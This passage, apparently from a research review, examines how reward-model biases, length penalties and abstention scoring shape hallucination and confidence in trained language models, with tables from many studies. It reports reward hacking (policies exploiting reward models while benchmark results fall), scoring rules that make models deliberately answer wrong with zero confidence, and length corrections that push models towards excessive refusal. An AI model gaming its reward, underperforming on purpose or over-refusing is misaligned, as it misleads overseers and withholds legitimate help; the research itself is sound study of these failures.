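With a weight of 1, the reward for length lowers confidence by 0.5 standard deviations and the reward for confidence raises it by the same amount, so a developer would see longer answers and no change in confidence. Removing the length bias raises confidence by 0.5 standard deviations, even though the judge's weight on confidence is the same in every row. It also lowers truthfulness, because longer answers were somewhat more truthful.

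The λ = 8 runs look more like the bottom row than the middle one. Training without a penalty had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, and λ = 4 was enough to bring them back to about their starting length. λ = 8 made them 22 tokens shorter than the starting model's, so it probably introduced a bias against length instead of just removing the old one. The changes in confidence and accuracy at λ = 4 were borderline statistically significant. The researchers attribute this to having only four seeds, but it may also be because a mild penalty does little harm.

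The researchers did not test the mechanism directly. They did not count hedges or measure whether these policies gained reward by sounding sure. Repeating the training with the same length penalty, but with the reward model's confidence bias corrected, would show whether that bias is involved. An independent audit that they cite did not cover confidence, but it found other biases in the same reward model. The reward model favoured 10 of 17 candidate traits that a stronger judge disliked, including invented supporting details.

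### Other reasons accuracy might fall

Dropping hedges doesn't explain why a model would get trivia questions wrong, since a guess is already only a few words long. The penalty may have reduced accuracy in some other way.

Length penalties can make models trained to reason step by step less accurate. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) reports that larger penalties shortened answers faster and lowered training accuracy more, even for the same reduction in length. Early in training, shorter answers to a given problem were more often correct, but this advantage weakened as training went on. In that setting, a penalty first removes redundant reasoning and later reasoning that the model needs.

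*DLER* (2025), from NVIDIA, attributes the problem to poor optimisation rather than the length penalty. Its training recipe kept a simple length limit but changed how rewards were normalised and which prompts each update used, among other things. It cut output length by over 70% while exceeding the accuracy of all earlier baselines. Poor optimisation could plausibly explain the λ = 8 runs too. Their settings imply that each update used four answers to a single prompt, which made the training signal noisy, and the runs ended with very different results.

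Not all length penalties have serious side effects. The LessWrong post *side effects of length penalty in rl* describes training two reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on maths problems using GRPO with a length penalty. The models took some shortcuts, but the researchers found nothing too concerning. The models' written reasoning also became more faithful on a test that plants hints in the questions.

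A length penalty doesn't necessarily change other behaviours that correlate with length. The penalty Lamparth and colleagues used had no significant effect on how often their model abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back. They also examined 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter, so a length penalty might be expected to favour sycophancy. But the starting model already abandoned correct answers under pushback 65% of the time, which left less room for an increase, and giving in to pushback is a different behaviour from endorsing someone's conduct.

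### Why fixed test answers can miss the problem

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. They might check that its scores no longer correlate with length and that it still ranks good answers above bad ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can always tell whether a bias has been removed or has only moved.

Let *r* be the original score, *r*′ the corrected score, *q* the true quality and φ the list of features, such as length and confidence. The result of a test on fixed answers can depend only on how these four quantities are distributed across those answers. But the policy π′ trained on the corrected score also depends on the starting model π₀, because π′(*y*) is proportional to π₀(*y*) e^(*r*′(*y*)/β). Using a different starting model may therefore change the effect of the correction without changing the test result.

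The proof uses four starting models. The judge's original score is length + confidence + truthfulness, the corrected score is confidence + truthfulness, and true quality is truthfulness alone. The three features are uncorrelated in the test answers. The table gives the effect of the correction at β = 1. (It reverses one sign from the proof so that longer answers are less confident, as in the example above, and fills in one value that the proof leaves open.)

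| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with truthfulness | Change in confidence | Change in truthfulness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Answers improve, but confidence shifts |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Bias relocated, answers worse |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test answers and both scores are identical in all four cases, so even a tester who knew the true quality of every test answer would get the same results each time.

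This proves that such failures are possible but not that they are common, and fixed tests are still informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Xueru Wen and colleagues with ten reward models trained on labels with different amounts of noise. The models' accuracy on a fixed benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of the results under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO.

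A developer can partly get around the theorem by drawing the test answers from the starting model and weighting each one by e^(*r*′/β) to estimate what the trained policy would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely gives, because the sample will contain few of them.

### Measuring the trained policy's own answers

A more direct approach is to train one policy on the original score and another on the corrected score, then compare the answers they write. Call the two policies π and π′. The quantities to measure are

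$$\Delta_j=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\phi_j]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_j]\qquad\qquad \Delta J=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[q]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[q]$$

The first measurement is the change in the average of feature *j*, and the second is the change in average quality. If confidence shifts while quality stays the same or falls, the bias has moved. If quality falls and no other unwanted feature shifts, the correction went too far. The paper proves that these measurements are enough to identify the outcome, but this is nearly true by definition because the paper defines the outcomes by the same two quantities.

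Deciding what to measure is the hard part. Researchers have to choose the features in advance, and a bias may move to one they didn't choose. They also need a measure of quality, which the reward model was meant to provide. In the length-penalty experiment, the researchers used TriviaQA accuracy as true quality and treated stated confidence as irrelevant to it, so they classified the λ = 8 result as harmful substitution. If they had used MMLU accuracy, the same runs would have shown no loss of quality.

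They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the comparison with a second starting model from a different family.

### Two length corrections retested

Lamparth and colleagues used best-of-N to retest two published corrections. The first, from Fein and colleagues, removes the length direction from a reward model. The second, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), fits a smooth curve of score against length across many answers and subtracts that curve from the scores, so the reward model needs no retraining.

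A Llama model with 1 billion parameters wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each of five reward models selected the answer it scored highest. Across all the answers to AlpacaEval prompts, the curve method cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037, which by that measure almost eliminated the bias.

But best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. A curve fitted across prompts also reflects differences between prompts, since some call for longer answers and may get higher scores for other reasons. Subtracting that curve can therefore overcorrect the scores of answers to the same prompt.

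The table shows the within-prompt correlation for each reward model, then how often the corrected model's picks beat the original's in a length-adjusted comparison.

| Reward model | Original correlation | After curve method | After direction removed | Wins, curve method | Wins, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
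| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The curve method left all four newer reward models with a bias against long answers, but its effects on quality were small and mixed. On maths problems from GSM8K, it lowered the accuracy of the answers that AllenAI's model picked from 71.5% to 67.9% and changed accuracy for the other three by less than a percentage point.

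The within-prompt correlation doesn't predict these outcomes well either. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B ended up with the strongest bias against length under the curve method, yet its picks improved. AllenAI's model had almost no correlation left after the other correction, and its picks got worse. The researchers measured no features other than length, so they can't tell whether a bias moved to another feature or the correction removed useful information.

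The comparison may also favour the direction method, which Fein and Lamparth helped to devise, because they ran the curve method only at its default strength. When Huang and colleagues trained policies with DPO on the corrected scores, the length-adjusted win rate rose by roughly 7 to 9.5 percentage points.

### Thirty published repairs

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference training, checking what each had measured on the trained or selected answers.

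- In five, quality fell in at least one setting. Two of these are the corrections they retested, and the evidence against both comes from the retests.
- Twelve reported better quality but didn't track enough other features to rule out a relocated bias.
- Thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on the quality of the policy's answers.

None of the 30 measured the confidence of the policy's answers. None met the paper's full standard for showing that a bias had gone, but that standard is strict and most of the papers predate it. A repair could have worked without meeting it, and the twelve with better quality may well have done so.

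A few of the papers suggest that a length correction can push a model towards refusing. In a 2025 experiment by Miao and colleagues, policies trained with a length penalty still got worse late in training, and the remaining fault was excessive caution. They showed this with examples and didn't compare the results with training without the penalty. In a 2026 study, George Wang and colleagues reweighted a reward model's training data to reduce the model's biases. The model's accuracy then fell by 44 points on the easy version of a test of responses to safety-related prompts, because the reweighting had given less weight to examples in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal. They didn't train a policy with this reward model.

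*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tested whether correcting known errors stops a policy from finding new ones. During training, the researchers collected answers that exploited the reward model. They paired each with a high-scoring answer to the same prompt, one without any of the known faults, and trained a new reward model on these pairs. They then optimised a policy against the new model. As in the first run, the policy's results on a separate benchmark rose and then fell while its reward kept climbing. Most of the faults in the second run differed from those in the first.

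## Scoring rules that make guessing pay

A judge that has the right answer to every question can still train a model to invent facts if it scores abstentions, meaning replies such as "I don't know", wrongly. Many training runs use a checker that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so an honest "I don't know" gets the same score as a false answer.

### When a guess is worth making

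Suppose a right answer earns *R*, a wrong answer *W* and an abstention *A*. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *pR* + (1 − *p*)*W* on average. This is more than *A* when

$$p>\frac{A-W}{R-W}$$

If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the confidence threshold for answering is zero. Any guess with some chance of being right then raises the expected score, even a birthday picked at random. The threshold rises to *t* if abstaining still earns 0 but a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*).

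| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Guessing pays when the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | −3 | 0 | 75% |
| 1 | −9 | 0 | 90% |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0% |
| 2 | −3 | 0 | 60% |

The fifth row shows that a heavy charge for errors achieves nothing if abstention carries the same charge.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, compared the last two rules in the table. They used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and on trivia questions from TriviaQA. The model could abstain by choosing a fifth option on MMLU or by saying "I don't know" on TriviaQA. They also measured how familiar each question was to the model before fine-tuning. For TriviaQA, they did this by sampling 12 answers to each question and counting the wrong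 ones.

On familiar questions, both policies answered mostly correctly. As questions became less familiar, the policy that lost 3 points for abstaining increasingly guessed, while the policy that lost nothing increasingly abstained. This matches the expected scores, since a blind guess among four letters earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average, which is better than losing 3 points for abstaining but worse than losing none. The two runs differed only in the score for abstaining, so that score caused the difference in behavior.

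Kang and colleagues explain the result by what a model can learn from a question whose answer it doesn't know. It can't easily learn the fact, but it can learn which kind of reply scores best across all such questions, and it falls back on that reply when it meets new ones. An experiment with SFT supports this. When the researchers labelled only the unfamiliar examples "I don't know", the model abstained more as test questions became less familiar. When they used the same number of these labels without regard to familiarity, the model abstained about equally often on all questions. (Their experiments with longer texts concern a different fault, a reward model that misjudges facts.)

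### Errors that begin in pretraining

A scoring rule can encourage guessing, but false statements can also arise in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model would make errors even if its training text contained none.

Their argument turns the language model into a classifier. Take a set of plausible statements, of which *V* are valid and *E* are errors. Build a test in which half the items come from the training text and half are errors drawn at random. Label an item valid if the language model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, and invalid otherwise. Then

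$$\text{share of errors in the model's output}\ \ge\ 2\times(\text{misclassification rate})-\frac{V}{E}-\delta$$

where δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the items labelled valid and the share of the training text that they make up.

The proof starts from twice the misclassification rate, which equals the share of errors labelled valid plus the share of training text labelled invalid. The model gives each error labelled valid a probability above 1/*E*, so the share of errors labelled valid is at most their total probability. The share of training text labelled invalid is within δ of the total probability that the model gives to everything labelled invalid. Some of that probability goes to errors, and the rest goes to valid statements. Each of these valid statements gets at most 1/*E*, so together they get at most *V*/*E*. Adding these limits together gives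 the bound.

Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by rescaling some probabilities. A pretrained model should therefore make errors wherever valid statements are hard to tell from invalid ones. Birthdays are the standard example, because each person has 364 wrong dates and no pattern in the text helps to pick out the right one. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, which appear many times.

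The bound does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished chatbot. A program that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no errors, though it predicts text poorly. Later training could teach models to abstain, so the large amount of guessing that remains afterward still needs an explanation.

### Benchmarks that give no credit for doubt

Kalai and colleagues blame the way benchmarks are graded. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining and charge nothing for a wrong answer, so a guess is always worth making. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a scale, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score below a fair answer with a hallucination in it. They propose that benchmarks state a threshold *t* in the question and charge *t*/(1 − *t*) for errors. (The 2025 paper gives the charge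 for a 75% threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly ahead. A charge of just 0.05 points for each wrong answer would reverse the order.

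This argument concerns tests, not the rewards used in training. The researchers did not train a model under different rules, and OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The proposed link is that developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by their benchmark scores. This link is plausible but limited, since OpenAI released the newer model in the SimpleQA comparison despite its lower accuracy.

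Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the paper published in *Nature*, tested a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this cut errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer judging by accuracy would reject it. When the question stated how much credit an abstention would earn, the remedy improved all four models' scores at every threshold tested. At a threshold of zero, where abstaining is pointless, the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead.

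Models still guessed too much when they were told the penalty for an error. Without the remedy, all four models scored worse at thresholds of 75% and 90% than they would have by abstaining on every question.

Critics often say that research on selective prediction, which studies when a model should decline to answer, had already established the point about guessing. Kalai and colleagues call penalties for errors a "classic approach" in the *Nature* version, and school exams have used them for decades. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* cites a 1966 paper on scoring rules that reward people for reporting their probabilities honestly. The newer parts of the argument are the bound on pretraining errors and the proposal to change the main benchmarks and state the scoring rule in each question, instead of adding more specialised tests.

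### Changing the price of "I don't know"

More direct evidence comes from training the same model under different rules. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO on factual questions from the CRAG dataset. One rule gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The other differed only in giving 0 for abstaining, so answering scores better than abstaining on average only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The table shows results for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over CRAG and three other sets of questions. In some tests the model also received retrieved documents that might contain the answer.

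| Documents | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| No | Abstaining earns −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| No | Abstaining earns 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Yes | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Yes | Abstaining earns −1 | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Yes | Abstaining earns 0 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Without documents, the policy trained to treat abstention as an error answered 48.5 percentage points more of the questions than the other policy, but got only 5.7 points more of the questions right. By this rough comparison, about 12% of its extra answers were correct, so the other policy mostly abstained on questions where a guess would have been wrong.

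Abstention disappeared because GRPO compares each answer with its group's average, and under the first rule an abstention can never score above that average. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, they all score −1 and the policy learns nothing. If the group also contains a right answer, abstentions score below average and become less likely. Under the second rule, an abstention scores above average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, which is the 50% threshold applied to the model's own samples.

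Wei and colleagues also varied the score for abstaining while keeping the other two scores fixed. These results are for the Llama model on CRAG, with documents.

| Score for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Abstention increased with the score for abstaining, as the theory predicts. Raising that score from 0 to 0.5 increased abstention by 9.7 percentage points and reduced right answers by 6.1, so about 63% of the newly withheld answers would have been right, which is between the two thresholds. When the score rose from −0.5 to 0, only 13% of the newly withheld answers would have been right. That is below the 25% threshold, so the policy in the first row was still making some guesses that scored worse on average than abstaining under its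 own rule.

The researchers conclude that a score of 0 for abstaining is best, but they measure quality as right answers minus wrong ones, which also gives abstentions 0. If an abstention were worth half a point to users, the policy in the last row would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The right score for an abstention depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

Training on CRAG also reduced wrong answers on GSM8K maths problems from 16.3% to 12.7% and slightly increased right ones. SFT that used "I don't know" as the label for questions the model couldn't answer generalised badly, and the resulting model abstained on 91% of the maths problems.

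### Rules that make wrong answers pay

Rewarding expressions of doubt too generously causes the opposite problem. The 2026 comparison of reward functions found that rewarding only correctness left models the most overconfident. It also tested rules that reward accurate confidence ratings, and some of these led models to give wrong answers and report low confidence in them.

These rules are closely related to the guessing threshold. Suppose a model gives an answer with confidence *c*, and the judge treats this as a decision to guess at every threshold *t* below *c*. At each threshold, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*). Integrating these scores over the thresholds below *c*, with a weight of 2(1 − *t*), gives 1 − (1 − *c*)² for a right answer and −*c*² for a wrong one. This equals one point for being right, minus the Brier penalty for inaccurate confidence.

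Now multiply the Brier charge by *k*. A model that has a probability *p* of being right, and says so, earns on average

$$p-k\,p\,(1-p)$$

A model that gives a wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. If the Brier penalty has weight *k* = 1, a model that tries to answer and honestly reports its probability *p* of being right scores *p*² on average, which is never worse than 0. With *k* = 2, it averages *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is below 50%, so the model scores best by deliberately answering hard questions wrong and reporting zero confidence. If the rule drops the point for being right and keeps only the Brier penalty, the model can get the maximum score by doing this on every question.

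The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters after training under four such rules. The questions came with source texts, but the researchers had removed two at random to make some questions harder.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier charge (*k* = 1) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and Brier charge (*k* = 2) | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
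| Brier charge only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With *k* = 2, accuracy fell by the largest proportion on the medium and hard questions, which is consistent with the formula. The same rule reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of maths problems but made hardly any difference on another. A policy trained under such a rule might end up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

Rules without this incentive to fail mostly kept accuracy close to the level reached by rewarding correctness alone, but they don't guarantee that training will go well. One of them, which heavily penalises overconfidence, cut accuracy on the easier problems in a maths dataset from 53% to 33%.

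### Reasoning models rewarded for the final answer

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and developers often train them by checking only the final answer. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, claim that this training significantly increases hallucination. They compared reasoning models with related ordinary models on three benchmarks. Higher scores in the table mean less hallucination.

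| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0% | 70.6% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 45.2% | 51.8% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7% | 38.4% | 32.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 6.9% | 11.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 62.6% | 53.1% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 62.4% | 70.2% | 56.0% |

The largest drop is weak evidence about rewards, because R1-Distill-Qwen-7B learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's answers and had no reinforcement learning of its own. HaluEval-QA also asks the model to choose between two answers, so guessing would score about 50%, and its score of 11.6% suggests that it often failed to give a usable verdict. DeepSeek-R1, which did have reinforcement learning, scored worse than DeepSeek-V3, but OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, scored better than GPT-4o on all three benchmarks.

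Li and Ng also ran GRPO with a reward for the final answer alone and compared it with their method, which checks each sentence of the model's reasoning against evidence. Their method did better on HaluEval-QA throughout training. This shows that the extra check helped, but not that the simpler reward made the model worse than it was before training.

Their theory implies a problem that penalizing errors may not fix. If a model always gives the same wrong answer, every sample earns the same reward. A better reward for abstaining can therefore help only if the model sometimes abstains, as the Llama model in *TruthRL* already did before training.

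The *TruthRL* runs are better evidence on final-answer rewards, because they compare the same model before and after training. With no credit for abstaining, wrong answers rose by about ten points when the model answered from memory alone. When it was given documents, wrong answers fell for the Llama model and rose slightly for a Qwen model. Rewarding only the final answer removed abstention in every case, but wrong answers became more common only where correct answers increased by less than abstentions fell. The runs covered short factual questions and models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in a large reasoning model is uncertain.

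### How often leading models guess

Leading models differ widely in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, runs AA-Omniscience, a test of 3,000 factual questions described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers and abstentions combined. The October figures below come from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November figures from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

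| Model | Date | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum effort | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | November 2026 | 59% |

The rate covers only the questions a model doesn't get right, so it differs from the share of all answers that are false. A model that gets 90% of questions right and guesses on 59% of the rest answers about 6% of all questions wrong, while one that gets 40% right and guesses on 11% of the rest answers about 7% wrong.

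The same reward can produce any hallucination rate, so we can't infer from these figures how each developer scored abstention. Suppose two models follow the 50% threshold perfectly and both get 60% of the questions right. The first has a 60% chance of being right on every question, so it always answers, and its hallucination rate is 100%. The second is certain of 60% of the answers and has a 10% chance on the rest, so it answers only the questions it is certain of, and its rate is 0%.

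Real models also differ in how well they estimate their chances of being right, and a model that overestimates them will guess too often even under a well-designed scoring rule. Developers can also discourage guessing without involving the reward. They can include examples of abstention in SFT, tell the model at the start of a conversation to abstain when unsure, or add a check that makes it compare several answers before replying.

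In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in its overall index of model ability and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. For a model that gets half the questions right and guesses on half of the rest, another guess raises the index only if its chance of being right is above about 67%. This weighting therefore discourages weak guesses, yet several of the models near the top of the leaderboard still guess on half or more of the questions they can't answer correctly.

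The rate can also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Training may have scored abstention differently, or the newer model may be better at judging what it knows. We can't tell which from the test results alone.

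## Reward models that cannot tell true claims from invented ones

The scoring rules in the last section relied on an answer key. A biography or plot summary contains many claims and has no answer key, so developers often train a reward model to judge those claims. The reward model is a language model with gaps in its own knowledge, and it has to score even the claims it can't check. Kang and colleagues found that its scores for such claims depend on which examples it was trained on.

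### Scores for unfamiliar claims

They first trained reward models to mark short answers to MMLU and TriviaQA questions as correct (1) or wrong (0). In both versions of the training data, half of the answers to familiar questions were correct, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were all correct in one version and all wrong in the other. As test questions became less familiar, the first reward model drifted towards marking every answer correct and the second towards marking every answer wrong.

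A reward model's errors about unfamiliar claims therefore tend to go in one direction, determined by the training data, so a policy can learn from them.

### Why overrating does more harm than underrating

For longer answers, Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for each true claim and subtracted 3 for each false one. A claim the policy leaves out scores 0, so including one raises the expected score only if it is more than 60% likely to be true.

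Suppose a true detail is worth 2 points and a false one −3, and a policy could add ten details about an obscure person, two of them true. Adding all ten is worth 2 × 2 − 8 × 3 = −20 points. A reward model that scores every unfamiliar claim as true gives them +20, so training encourages the policy to add them. A reward model that scores every unfamiliar claim as false gives them −30, so the policy learns to leave them out. The second reward model is wrong about the two true details, but omitting them loses at most 4 points, and the policy may not have been able to tell which two were true anyway.

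Training makes the policy produce more of the claims that the reward model overrates and fewer of those it underrates, which changes how often each kind of error comes up. But if the reward model also gave low scores to things the policy knows, training would remove true statements from its answers.

### Biographies and plots

To label long answers, Kang and colleagues used FActScore, a measure that Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model splits an answer into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. The program then retrieves passages from a reference source, typically Wikipedia, and checks whether they support each statement. The score is

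$$\text{FActScore}=\frac{\text{number of supported facts}}{\text{number of facts}}$$

averaged over answers. For example, "Marie Curie was a Polish-born chemist who died in 1935" contains three facts. She died in 1934, so the sentence scores 67%. The original version lowers the score of answers with fewer than ten facts, because otherwise one safe sentence could score 100%.

A true claim that the source doesn't mention counts as unsupported, so the score depends on the source. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) used a similar measure on biographies. Checking claims against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered the share counted as supported by about twenty percentage points.

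FActScore was too slow and expensive to run on every answer during reinforcement learning, so Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict its verdicts. Each reward model split an answer into facts, predicted which were true and added up the points. Each learned from 10,000 labelled answers per task, and only the source of those answers differed:

- The standard reward model learned from answers by GPT-3.5. Some of these contained true facts that the reward model had no way of verifying, which taught it to give unfamiliar claims high scores.
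- The cautious reward model (the paper's term is "conservative") learned from answers by Llama 2 7B, the model it was built from. Llama 2 tends to make things up about subjects it doesn't know, so most unfamiliar claims in these answers had low scores.

The policies also started from Llama 2 7B. SFT taught them to write the first sentence of a Wikipedia entry about a person, book or film, and PPO then trained each policy against one of the two reward models. On samples from the SFT model, the standard reward model greatly overestimated the score of answers about unfamiliar subjects, while the cautious one did not. The table gives the share of true facts in the policies' answers.

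| Task | SFT only | PPO, standard reward model | PPO, cautious reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Plots | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

Training with the standard reward model still raised the share of true facts, so the model's errors weakened the training without reversing it. The improvement was about a third of the cautious model's on biographies and a quarter on plots. Both PPO policies stated about the same number of true facts, so the difference came from the number of false ones.

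When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show, the SFT model invented a yellow dog called Sam who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The policy trained with the cautious reward model described the show as a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer and has only one mistake.

The two PPO runs differed only in the reward model, so the reward model caused the gap, but it is less certain that its caution was the reason. The cautious reward model was trained on answers from the same base model as the policy. Its training data therefore included the kinds of mistakes the policy makes, and it may have scored them more accurately. Relabelling the unfamiliar claims in GPT-3.5's answers as false, and changing nothing else, would distinguish the two explanations. FActScore also labelled the training data as well as grading the results, so any systematic errors it makes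 could inflate the measured improvement.

A later result suggests that the match between reward model and policy can matter by itself. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy with PPO against 17 reward models. The policy's general performance dropped sharply when the reward model had started from a different model than the policy, even if that reward model scored well on the benchmark. In one such pairing, both models descended from the same pretrained Llama model, so a difference in pretrained knowledge can't easily explain the drop.

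### A helpfulness reward that favoured detail

Most chatbots learn from a general reward for helpfulness, which may give little weight to factual accuracy. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) examined such a reward using the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. After SFT on 3,200 human-written answers, the model graded its own answers out of five for qualities such as relevance, coverage, clarity and expertise. None of the five points explicitly required the claims to be true. The model then wrote four answers to each of about 20,000 further instructions, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each instruction formed a pair for DPO.

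The training improved helpfulness by the usual measure. On AlpacaEval, the new model beat the SFT model in 72.9% of comparisons, and its answers were 64% longer on average. The next table shows the results on three sets of factual prompts. Alpaca Fact contains the AlpacaEval prompts that call for facts, and FAVA contains knowledge-intensive prompts from several sources.

| Prompts | Change in length | True facts per answer | False facts per answer | FActScore |
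|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | +22% | 21.1 → 24.6 | 26.8 → 35.0 | 44.7% → 42.3% |
| Alpaca Fact | +64% | 16.7 → 22.9 | 29.0 → 34.6 | 38.6% → 41.6% |
| FAVA | +69% | 21.2 → 28.1 | 25.8 → 26.8 | 54.4% → 52.9% |

Answers contained more false statements on all three datasets, but also more true ones, and the share of true facts rose on Alpaca Fact. True claims made up only about 30% of the net increase for biographies, compared with 53% for Alpaca Fact and 87% for FAVA. (FActScore averages the share of true claims in each answer, so it could still fall on FAVA.) The biographies included little-known people, about whom extra detail is more likely to be invented. For the obscure actor Marianne McAndrew, the DPO model wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the SFT model wrote a fairly short one.

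Lin and colleagues then added a separate factuality reward. For instructions that called for facts, a program estimated the share of true claims in each answer, and the answers with the highest and lowest shares became additional DPO pairs. In the SFT stage, they also replaced the human answers to factual instructions with answers sampled from the pretrained model. Their full method, FLAME, combines both changes. The table gives FActScore on biographies and the win rate against ordinary training, meaning SFT on human answers followed by DPO for helpfulness. The last column gives FActScore from Amatya and colleagues' repeat of the experiment.

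| SFT answers to factual prompts | DPO pairs | FActScore | Win rate | FActScore, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | None | 44.7% | 27.1% | 53.9% |
| Human | Helpfulness | 42.3% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Human | Factuality | 47.1% | 40.8% | – |
| Human | Both | 44.9% | 51.7% | – |
| Model's own | None | 49.5% | 29.1% | 54.6% |
| Model's own | Helpfulness | 46.3% | 50.4% | – |
| Model's own | Both (FLAME) | 47.9% | 51.2% | 54.2% |

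FLAME scored 5.6 points higher on FActScore than ordinary training, with a similar win rate. But the factuality reward alone added only 2.6 points, while the change to SFT alone added 4.0. Even FLAME's final model was less accurate on biographies than its own SFT model.

When Lin and colleagues added the factuality reward to ordinary training, answers on Alpaca Fact became only 4% shorter but contained 17% fewer false claims and slightly more true ones. A preference for longer answers therefore can't explain all of the false claims that ordinary training produced.

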